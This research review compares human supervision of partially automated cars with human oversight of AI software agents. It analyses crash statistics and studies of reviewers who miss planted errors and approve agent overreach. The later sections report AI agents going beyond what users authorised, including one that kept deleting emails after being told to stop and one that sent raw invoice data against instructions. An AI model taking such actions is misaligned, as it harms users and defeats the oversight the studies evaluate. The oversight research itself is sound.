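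Solís-Marcos and colleagues suggest that people with too little to do either have less attention available or make less effort. But a smaller response to the tones could also mean that participants were paying more attention to the car, which they had been told was not fully reliable and which sometimes drifted in its lane. Strayer and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain slow responses to the buzzer. Participants in the Solís-Marcos study gave low ratings of mental demand, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out. The finding is also uncertain because it comes from 20 people and the other measures of attention, including an earlier brain response to the tones, did not differ between the modes.

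Drivers' alertness may depend more on how much they have to do than on whether the car steers. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2023) describes a test-track experiment in which 23 adults were sleepier and under less mental load at Level 3, where the driver need not watch the road, than at Level 2 or when driving by hand. Having to supervise at Level 2 may keep people fairly alert, at least while they take the job seriously.

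### Beginners on short drives, with company

The Utah participants had good reason to supervise carefully, because the system was unfamiliar to them and 80% said afterwards that they would not feel comfortable using it without monitoring the car closely. Owners may feel differently after six months. Lohani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which automation lowered the perceived workload of experienced users but not of beginners, and in the Utah group's later study with borrowed cars, drivers used their phones more over the weeks.

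The drives were also too short to count as a vigilance task by See's half-hour minimum, and drivers rested after each one.

The researcher in the passenger seat could also have hidden a difference between the two modes. Lohani and colleagues argue that this could not have biased the comparison, because the researcher was there in both modes. But if company keeps everyone awake, drivers will look equally alert in both, even if those supervising alone would have nodded off. The ban on phones and music had a similar effect. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (2020), the sponsor's summary, called the results "promising" but noted that many owners never get the training these drivers received.

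Within those limits, the main finding holds up. People new to partial automation showed no large change in arousal on short supervised drives. *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload, visual behavior and engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) supports this. It combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no significant difference in mental workload between partly automated and manual driving. An average near zero could still hide opposite effects in beginners and experienced users, or on busy and empty roads.

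But drivers with normal arousal can still supervise poorly. The Utah researchers staged no hazards, and they excluded from the analysis any stretch where a driver had to deal with debris or pull over for an emergency vehicle. So they could not have found the missed hazards and late braking that appeared in the simulator experiments.

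## Manufacturers' figures, crash records and insurance claims

Carmakers and insurers have crash records that cover billions of miles, far more driving than any experiment. By Tesla's own figures, drivers using its most advanced supervised system have about half as many serious crashes per mile as people driving Teslas by hand on the same classes of road. An independent study of other makes found that partial automation made no difference. Neither result measures how attentive the drivers were, because a crash rate also depends on how often the software makes a mistake.

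### Who produces the evidence

Much of this evidence was produced, supplied or selected by the company under scrutiny, or came from researchers who relied on that company for money, access or goodwill.

A company has the most control over the figures it publishes about its own product. Tesla, for example, decides which crashes to count, what to compare them with and when to publish. Outsiders see totals instead of individual crashes.

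A regulator that analyses company data can demand more detail. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in April 2026. According to EVwire, the RDW's assessment included 1.8 million kilometres of data and more than 1,000 test runs. Tesla says the RDW also spent several months helping to audit its North American collision records, including checking that each crash was listed under the right driving mode. Such an audit can catch counting errors, but it can't supply information that Tesla doesn't have.

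Industry also pays for academic research. The consortium that funds the MIT programme includes carmakers, parts suppliers and insurers. The car insurers that fund IIHS have a reason to find out what prevents crashes, because fewer crashes mean fewer claims to pay. But they would also save money if courts made carmakers pay for more crashes, and stricter limits on automation would cost them little.

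Reagan and colleagues came from both IIHS and MIT, so the two institutions are not rivals. The MIT programme produced the reassuring 2019 paper as well as the recordings used in the less reassuring studies of drivers' glances, so its funding alone can't explain why the findings differ.

A survey reported in July 2026 is a weaker kind of industry-funded evidence, mainly because it collected opinions rather than observations of drivers. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 30% of more than 1,000 transport specialists named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems. The Italian brake maker Brembo paid for the survey, and blaming drivers suits companies that sell to carmakers. However, two-thirds of the specialists also thought that advertising overstated what the systems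 can do, a finding much less favorable to carmakers.

Bias can also arise without a financial interest. People who admire a product, as some of MIT's forum recruits probably did, may supervise it unusually well or trust it too much. The openpilot recordings that Wang and Zhou analysed are largely independent of the carmakers, but many of them still come from enthusiasts.

### What Tesla counts and what it compares

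According to Rallies' *Tesla’s FSD Logs 8.2B Miles with 7x Fewer Collisions*, Tesla's headline figure for 2026 is 5.3 million miles driven in North America with FSD on for every "major collision", which the company advertises as "7x fewer" than average. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Safety Data* (2026) reports 830 of these collisions in the twelve months to February. The comparison figures below come from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

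| Type of driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven by hand, without them | 855,000 |
| Tesla's estimate of the US average | 660,000 |

FSD's figure for distance travelled between major collisions is eight times the US average. But a Tesla with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings, travels 3.3 times as far as average when a person is driving it. Only the remaining factor of 2.4 could be due to FSD.

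Even the factor of 3.3 is doubtful. Tesla counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that works only once. For the US average, Tesla divides the distance all American vehicles travel by the number of vehicles in a federal sample of crashes in which at least one car needed towing. Many of those crashes don't set off an airbag. Reuters (2026) asked Marco Benedetti, a former statistician at the US road safety regulator, to redo the comparison using only airbag crashes for both groups. Tesla was then claiming that its driver-assistance systems were ten times safer than the average driver, and the correction reduced that to about three times. If a similar correction applied to the 2026 figures, hand-driven Teslas with active safety features would do only slightly better than the average American vehicle. Reuters also notes that the average American vehicle is 12.8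 years old, whereas the average Tesla is 4.1.

Some errors may bias the comparison against Tesla. The company points out that the police never hear about many crashes, including an estimated 32% of those with injuries, so the US average omits them. Crashes that need a tow truck probably go unreported less often.

Tesla also publishes separate US averages for highways and other roads, but the federal data don't contain that split. The company estimated it from the pattern of crashes in its own manually driven cars, so the two averages are not independent measurements of how other Americans drive.

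Comparing Teslas with other Teslas avoids most of these problems, but the way Tesla counts crashes still matters. A "minor" collision must change the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A two-tonne car that hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h slows by less than 2 km/h, so Tesla would not count the crash unless it also set off a restraint. The resulting collision rate is therefore a poor measure of pedestrian safety.

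Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the five seconds before impact, whereas the US regulator requires companies to report crashes if the system was on within the 30 seconds before impact. If FSD makes a mistake and the driver takes over but crashes six seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual. Its 2025 data contain 382 major collisions with FSD and 12,668 in hand-driven cars with active safety features. Reclassifying 40 crashes from manual to FSD would raise the FSD total by about 10% but lower the manual total by only about 0.3%.

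The engineer Phil Koopman adds in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the worst crashes may destroy the equipment that reports them. He says he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla reported receiving no data. Missing such crashes would make Teslas look safer than they are compared with other cars. It should matter less when comparing FSD with manual driving in Teslas, unless crashes with FSD on are more likely to destroy the equipment.

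### How a system with no effect can look twice as safe

Motorways have no junctions, pedestrians or oncoming traffic, and people crash less often per mile on them than on other roads. A system that people use mostly on motorways will therefore have a low crash rate even if it does not improve safety.

In this invented example, drivers crash once per million miles on motorways and five times per million miles elsewhere, whether or not the system is on.

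| | System on | Driving by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway miles | 85 million | 45 million |
| Motorway crashes | 85 | 45 |
| Miles on other roads | 15 million | 55 million |
| Crashes on other roads | 75 | 275 |
| Total crashes in 100 million miles | 160 | 320 |

The system has no effect on the crash rate on either kind of road, but it appears to halve the rate overall. Statisticians call this confounding, because the type of road affects both whether drivers use the system and how likely they are to crash. One remedy is to calculate how many crashes manual drivers would have had on the same mixture of roads as drivers using the system. The total is 85 + 75, or 160, the same number that occurred with the system on.

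Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which supports the company's application for EU approval, has enough detail for the same calculation with real data. It covers North America from January to October 2025. The FSD figures are for cars with Tesla's newer computer, and the manual figures are for cars with active safety features.

| Road class | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions with FSD | Expected at the manual rate |
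|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 142 | 257 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 29 | 92 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 162 | 321 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 49 | 82 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 382 | 752 |

FSD's unadjusted rate of major collisions is 61% below the manual rate, and 49% below after adjustment for road class. Road class explains part of the apparent benefit but far from all of it, and with 382 collisions, chance could not plausibly explain the rest.

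The remaining gap could come from other differences. Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust these figures for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and describes the results as associations, not causal estimates. In the Utah study with borrowed cars, drivers used automation less in bad weather, roadworks and slow traffic. Roads within a class also vary. Koopman cites Pennsylvania figures in which the fatality rate per mile on state highways with ordinary junctions was 6.5 times that on the state's toll motorway. Owners who pay for FSD may also be more careful drivers, or live in places with better roads.

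Driving conditions could explain the whole gap only if they were about half as dangerous with FSD on as in manual driving on the same class of road. That is a large difference, but not an impossible one. Tesla could test the idea by counting how often another car hits the back of a Tesla waiting at a red light, since FSD can do little to prevent those crashes. If those crashes were also half as common with FSD on, the likely reason would be easier conditions or quieter places.

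Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted Tesla's older Autopilot figures for road type and drivers' ages, and most of the apparent advantage disappeared. Autopilot was mainly a motorway system, so its figures were more exposed to confounding by road type than FSD's are. Koopman concluded in November 2025 that Tesla's FSD report supported no useful claims about safety. That now seems too strong, because the later dashboard gives collisions and miles for each class of road, and a difference of about half remains when the same classes are compared. That difference is still unexplained, and it isn't evidence about partial automation in other makes.

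Tesla's European claim rests on much less data. Thai (2026) reports that, by Tesla's count, drivers in five EU countries had 5.2 times fewer collisions with FSD than by hand, over 65 million kilometres. At the North American rates, FSD would have about eight major collisions in that distance, or 32 including minor ones. With only eight collisions, the observed rate could easily be half or twice the true rate by chance.

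### The 40% claim

In January 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation into the crash that killed Joshua Brown. It reported that Teslas had crashed almost 40% less often after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. The rate of crashes that set off an airbag had fallen from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles. Tesla could now cite a federal agency's estimate of the safety benefit, but NHTSA had calculated it from data that Tesla supplied, and the agency did not publish those data.

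Randy Whitfield of the consultancy Quality Control Systems, whom The Drive lists among the critics of Tesla's safety claims, asked for the data and had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to get them. He published his analysis in 2019, two years after the original claim. The main problem was the mileage data. NHTSA needed each car's mileage at the time Tesla installed Autosteer to calculate crash rates before and after. That figure was missing or uncertain for more than half of the roughly 44,000 cars, and the calculation left out many of the miles driven before installation.

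Missing mileage records can make a software update appear to improve safety when the crash rate hasn't changed. Suppose a group of cars travels 10 million miles before an update and 10 million after it, with ten crashes in each period. The true rate is one crash per million miles in both periods. If 4 million of the earlier miles are missing from the records, the earlier rate appears to be 1.67 per million, and the update appears to have cut the crash rate by 40%.

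Whitfield found 5,714 cars with apparently complete mileage. Among these, airbag crashes rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles, after Tesla installed Autosteer. This doesn't prove that Autosteer caused crashes, because the cars were only about an eighth of the total and may have been unusual, and the number of crashes was small. Neither analysis considered whether Autosteer was on during a crash, only whether the car had it. NHTSA itself said in 2018 that it had not assessed how well Autosteer worked. Whitfield's analysis did show that the data could not support the 40% claim.

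Readers of the 2017 report could not have found the error because the agency published only the two rates. To check a figure like this, outsiders need the crash and mileage data for each car, with any missing data noted. They still need this data when a regulator has published the figure, although an agency that asks for the raw data can catch mistakes more easily than one that accepts a summary.

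NHTSA still doesn't collect mileage routinely. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged the agency to require it. They also complained that Tesla, alone among the companies that report crashes, regularly withholds details as confidential business information. Tesla's dashboard is more open, because anyone can repeat the adjustment for road class above, but it still doesn't let outsiders check individual crashes.

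### Evidence from crash records and claims

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS studied partial automation without relying on a manufacturer's figures. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) reports that she compared the crash rates of Nissans and BMWs that had Level 2 systems with those of the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features. The Nissans were Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, and the BMWs were from 2013 to 2017. After she accounted for headlight quality, visibility and other factors, the cars with Level 2 systems did not crash less often. She concluded that partial automation is a convenience feature. IIHS released her report in 2024, and a journal version followed in 2025.

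The Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, analyses insurance claims instead of crash reports. It has likewise found little or no further drop in claims when cars have partial automation as well as crash-avoidance features. The two organisations share funders and study some of the same car models, so their results support each other less than those of two unrelated studies would.

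These studies have an important advantage over Tesla's because they compare all the driving done by cars with the system and cars without it. People's choice to switch the system on in easy conditions therefore doesn't bias the comparison. But the drivers may still differ, because buyers who pay for the automation may drive more miles or live in different places.

Most of a car's crashes happen with the automation off, which dilutes any effect on its total crash rate. Suppose people use a Level 2 system in conditions that account for 10% of their crashes. If the system halved the crash rate in those conditions, the total would fall by only 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, researchers would need about 6,000 crashes among cars with the system and another 6,000 among cars without it. If the system instead doubled the crash rate there, the total would rise by 10%, which would also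 be easy to miss in a smaller study.

So a finding of no difference is evidence against a large effect on overall safety, whether from the systems preventing crashes or from distraction causing extra ones. It doesn't establish that supervising is as safe as driving, mile for mile. The cars are also old, and results from a system that only keeps a BMW in its lane are weak evidence about one that turns left at city junctions.

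Insurance data by make are even harder to interpret. Koopman points out that Tesla's record for injury and medical claims is "lackluster", although the company advertises large safety gains. However, FSD on the newer computer accounted for only about 7% of the miles in Tesla's 2025 tables. Claims for the whole brand mostly reflect manual driving, so FSD could be quite safe or quite dangerous without changing them much.

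### Two crashes with BlueCruise

Federal investigators can reconstruct what a driver was doing in far more detail than any insurance record shows. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, finished reconstructing two crashes in March 2026. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while a camera checks that they are watching the road.

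One evening in February 2024, a Ford hit a stationary Honda at 75 mph in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The road was lit, the Honda had been in clear view for about 12 seconds, and another driver had just swerved around it. The Ford warned its driver about looking away 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. In the last five seconds he looked at the road for a total of about one second, and his final glance lasted 0.2 seconds. He told police and Ford that he had been looking at the car's screen for directions to a charging station.

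The camera failed to stop this because, as the NTSB found, even a brief glance at the road reset the timer for the next warning. A driver could look mostly at the screen and still avoid the warning by glancing up every few seconds.

Eight days later, a Ford in Philadelphia hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, killing the drivers of both. The NTSB found that the Ford's driver was impaired, and had probably been using a phone and relying too much on the automation. Its tests showed that the camera could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it.

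In both crashes, the driver and the car's software failed to brake. The NTSB judged that Ford's collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle approaching a stationary car at motorway speed at night.

The investigators also reviewed research on why a short look may not be enough. In one laboratory study, people who briefly saw road scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, drivers took 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds, and 1.5 seconds after glances shorter than 1.1 seconds. The hazard began only after they had looked back at the road. Glaser and colleagues found no such slowing in a similar experiment, but their participants only had to press a button.

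The NTSB attributed both crashes partly to overreliance on automation. There is very strong evidence that the San Antonio driver was not watching the road, but weaker evidence that automation was the reason, because people who drive by hand also look at screens and phones, and no investigator can rerun the trip without BlueCruise. His long glances away, despite two warnings, make overreliance a reasonable explanation, but they don't show how much less he would have looked at the screen if he had been steering.

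### Why investigations can't give a rate

The BlueCruise crashes prove that a driver can ignore a plainly visible car for many seconds while a monitoring system is running. One well-documented case is enough to prove this, and is a good reason to fix the monitoring system. But investigators only study trips that end in a crash. They have no comparable record of drivers who saw a stopped car in time, or of those who weren't looking but got through because the road was clear. The MIT disengagement study had the opposite problem, since its sample left out most failures, so neither sample can show how often supervisors miss hazards.

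Adding up the reported crashes doesn't solve this. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it and it involved a death, a trip to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deployment or a vehicle being towed. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 such crashes, about 85% of the total, while Ford had submitted 35 reports.

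The difference reflects reporting more than safety, because a company that makes more effort to detect crashes reports more of them and so looks more dangerous. Teslas automatically send crash data to the company, which is how Tesla learned of 83% of the crashes it reported. Ford's system did not alert the company when an airbag had gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum almost two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash when the NTSB called about a month later. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many Level 2 crashes.

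A rising crash count is also ambiguous, because the crash rate can fall at the same time if people drive more miles. Anderson reports in *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes* that Tesla submitted 207 Level 2 crashes for May 2026, its highest monthly total. According to Drive Tesla Canada, Tesla's customers were driving more than 20 million miles a day with FSD by early that year, over three times the average in Tesla's 2025 tables. Those tables cover only cars with the newer computer, so the true growth may have been smaller.

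NHTSA also investigates possible defects, and its investigations can lead to recalls. One began in 2021 after Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles, and led to a 2023 recall in which Tesla changed its software to better detect and warn inattentive drivers. The agency then opened a second one into whether the changes were enough, which Reuters counted in May 2026 among four active investigations of Autopilot and FSD. Another covers dozens of cases in which cars using FSD ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic. A third concerns at least nine incidents, one of them fatal, in poor visibility such as fog or sun glare. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths from the federal records, with many details redacted.

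CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford's BlueCruise following fatal crashes* reports that NHTSA upgraded its investigation of 129,222 Ford vehicles to an engineering analysis, the stage before it decides on a recall. According to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*, NHTSA found that BlueCruise may struggle to detect stationary vehicles at motorway speed, especially in poor light. Most of these investigations are about what the software fails to do, and only the one that followed the 2023 recall is mainly about whether the car keeps its driver attentive.

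### Attention and software in one number

Even a perfectly accurate crash rate would not measure how well drivers supervise, because better software can hide worse supervision. Suppose the software mishandles one hazard in 100 and drivers miss a tenth of those errors, which gives one crash per 1,000 hazards. A new version mishandles only one in 1,000, but drivers have relaxed and miss half of the errors. The crash rate has halved to one per 2,000 hazards, even though drivers are five times as likely to miss an error.

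Tesla's data are consistent with drivers becoming less watchful, but also with drivers being as watchful as before. From 2024 to 2025, the rate of major collisions with FSD on urban collector roads fell by 43%. Tesla says drivers also disengaged the system less often, and concludes that FSD is getting safer "even as drivers rely on it more". On highways, where a vigilance decrement is most likely, the rate rose by 17%, but the 95% interval runs from a 21% fall to a 75% rise. These figures can't show whether highway drivers became less attentive.

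As more direct evidence, Tesla reports that its driver-monitoring system gave a warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes. Tesla interprets this as high attentiveness, but that interpretation depends on what triggers a warning, as the BlueCruise crashes show. A driver who looks at the road but expects the car to deal with everything would probably never get one. Tesla also reports that more than 90% of drivers in Europe checked a mirror, window or screen before a lane change, but those were drivers of its engineering cars, not customers.

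Tesla reports a third as many signs of fatigue on highways with FSD as in manual driving. Some of that difference may be real, since carmakers sell these systems partly as a way to make driving less tiring. But Tesla's drowsiness warning responds to driving patterns that suggest fatigue as well as to the driver's face. If the system uses the same cues in both modes, a sleepy driver would show fewer of them when the car steers itself.

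The combined crash rate may be the right measure for a regulator deciding whether to allow FSD, provided that the comparison with manual driving is fair. But regulators also set rules for what the driver must do. Tesla has asked European authorities to let FSD start a lane change or other manoeuvre even if the car has just warned the driver for not paying attention. To judge that request, the authorities need to know how often an inattentive driver would catch a bad lane change, and they can't work that out from the total number of crashes.

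## Evidence on people supervising AI software agents

An AI software agent is a program built on a language model that acts by itself, such as by editing files, running commands or filling in web forms, while a person sets the task and is responsible for the result. Evidence on how well people supervise agents conflicts in much the same way as the evidence on driving. One developer's usage records suggest that experienced users monitor their agents closely. But when researchers plant errors in an agent's work, people miss many of them, and in one large test they missed most.

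### Approvals and interruptions

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. At that time the agent asked for permission before each action unless the user had turned on automatic approval. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Users can also interrupt the agent while it works. Beginners did this in 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between one instruction and its next stop), and experienced users in about 9%.

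Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users stop checking every step and monitor the agent, intervening when something goes wrong. That would be close to what the MIT researchers called functional vigilance. But the number of interruptions depends on both how many problems arise and how many the user notices, as these invented figures show.

| Per 100 turns | Beginner | Experienced and more watchful | Experienced with harder work |
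|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| Noticed, and the user interrupts | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Missed | 5 | 1 | 9 |

Both experienced users interrupt in 9% of turns, but one misses nine times as many problems as the other. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks. Beginners also have less need to interrupt, because someone who approves each step can refuse a bad command when the agent asks.

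Longer turns could have the same effect. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, a typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions and one from an expert led to about twelve. Expertise is not the same as experience with the tool, but if turns grow as much with experience, beginners would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times.

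People often interrupt agents for reasons other than catching errors. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that people also step in when an agent goes against a preference they never mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste.

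Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. The company says these users needed to intervene less because the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks had doubled. That may well be right, but if we interpret a rise as active monitoring and a fall as a better agent, both trends look reassuring. Only a count of the errors users missed could show that supervision was inadequate.

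Approval rates are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. If 5 requests in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of all requests, which is higher than either reported rate. Users who approve 97% refuse 30 requests in 1,000, and those 30 could include all five dangerous ones or none of them.

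Anthropic suspects habit, partly because the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. However, people can reject a plan for many reasons besides danger, and doing so may be the easiest way to ask for changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking people to confirm each action.

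### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study to measure how often people refuse dangerous commands when asked for approval. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated check, in which another AI model reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

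The study has one observation from each of 1,053 people, so chance is a minor concern, and the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 16%. It is less clear how far the result applies to people's own projects, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a destructive command would not have harmed anything of theirs. Some may have reasoned like the Volvo employees who let the car hit a rubbish bag.

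Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more requests. This resembles a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. If those who clicked through fastest also saw the most requests, the late group would contain more careless testers. Someone who has seen 50 harmless requests also has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

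Anthropic published these figures about its own product as it made the automated check the default. It had been more cautious in the earlier post. The check had missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and Anthropic wrote that switching to it was "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. The experiment suggests that few people review actions that carefully, at least when the project isn't theirs.

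### Errors that look like good work

Academic researchers have found higher detection rates, though still low enough to be a concern. The most detailed of these experiments is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in the other two, such as ignoring refunds when adding up a customer's charges. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

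Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. They made at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 cases, but often they just reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check itself. In five cases they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

Detection rose from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results from the first. They checked no more often, but appear to have chosen better checks and better understood what they found. Feedback helped Mackworth's volunteers too, but here it also gave participants reason to expect tricks. One reported suspecting "a trap in the questions".

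The effect of a visible failure may not last. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people. Dissanayake and colleagues also did not have a comparison group write the functions by hand, so nobody knows how many errors these programmers would have made and missed in their own code.

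Sometimes people approve a bad action because the request leaves out what they need to know. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user has allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it to the auditor under a harmless-sounding name. Volunteers who saw an ordinary request with a short description approved 55% of the bad actions, compared with 24% for those whose screen quoted the original instruction and traced the file back to its source.

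People with the fuller screen also refused more harmless actions (14%, compared with 8%), but caution doesn't explain the whole improvement, because sensitivity (d′), calculated from each group's pooled answers, rose from about 1.3 to 1.8. Most of the gain came from the information itself. A plain log with the same information reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the remaining difference between the log and the fuller screen could be due to chance.

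A better display can also make people more confident without making them better at finding errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 12 employees of a large technology company judged answers from a web-browsing agent. Half the answers were wrong, and the errors were the agent's own rather than planted. A redesigned display raised accuracy from 73% to 77%, but the published results imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose only because they rejected two fewer correct answers. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

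| Experiment | How common errors were | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | One task in three | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary request | Half | 45% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, either display | Half | 54% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest screen | Half | 76% |

People caught the smallest share of errors where errors were rarest, as expected from research on rare hazards. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity is the cause, but high error rates almost certainly make reviewers look more effective than they are. If only one request in 1,000 were bad, volunteers who behaved like those with the fullest screen would refuse nearly 190 harmless requests for each bad one they caught, and few people would keep refusing that often.

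### When supervision helped

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included the equivalent of manual driving, because participants did some tasks themselves and supervised recordings of an agent doing others. The websites used dark patterns, which are designs that trick people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as boxes ticked in advance. Participants avoided the tricks more often when supervising than when doing the tasks themselves for 10 of the 16 designs, equally often for four and less often for two. Averaged across the designs, avoidance was 85% when supervising, compared with 72% without the agent. For settings chosen in advance, it was 80%, compared with 33%.

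Part of the improvement came from participants giving up. They often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, which counted as avoiding the trick and had little consequence in an experiment. Participants also noticed less of the page when supervising. They reported seeing no manipulation 66% of the time, compared with 59% when working alone, and some looked only at the product the agent had picked. The person and the agent together therefore got better results even though the person's attention narrowed. Crash rates can likewise improve while drivers notice less.

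People also did fairly well in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In this study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance. The first group blocked 20 percentage points more of the overreach than the rules did, and the automated reviewer blocked 14.5 points more than the rules. Based on the published counts, the first group blocked about 60% of the overreach and the automated reviewer about 54%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

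Anthropic's testers, by contrast, did far worse than an automated check. The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. Yan's participants judged a short series of everyday actions, over a third of which were bad. Anthropic's testers judged technical commands, nearly all harmless. The experiments also used different automated reviewers. Neither experiment can establish whether people or software are generally better at reviewing what agents do.

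### Code that people have already accepted

Before a programmer's proposed change (a "pull request") joins a project, a colleague usually reviews it for errors. Public records from the code-hosting site GitHub suggest that this safeguard is weaker for AI-assisted code. In a sample of open-source AI research projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of changes made without AI, and that the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per line had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes.

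Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated changes in their sample got no review, and that other AI agents did much of the reviewing there was. Fewer comments could mean less scrutiny or cleaner code, and approvals are ambiguous in the same way.

One company's records look more reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) checked whether programmers had to repair AI-written changes more often. Within a week of an AI-written change, they submitted a bug fix 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. They also submitted new features 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than specifically with repairs. However, this measure misses defects that nobody noticed, a limitation it shares with MIT's sample of disengagements.

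Other field measures have the same problem. Anthropic counts a session as a verified success if a model judges that the user got what they wanted and there is hard evidence, such as passing tests. Much of the work in which Dissanayake's participants missed silent defects would probably have counted as a success. In a separate analysis limited to real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The gap could arise if the safety systems flag the two kinds of session differently.

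### How far the comparison with driving goes

A driver may have one second to respond, whereas an agent that asks permission waits for an answer. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study typically took 16 to 39 seconds to answer, depending on the display. Automatic approval removes that pause. Yan mentions a safety researcher whose agent began deleting her emails and continued after she told it to stop. Such cases may be uncommon, since Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents were irreversible. For reversible actions, finding an error matters much more than finding it quickly.

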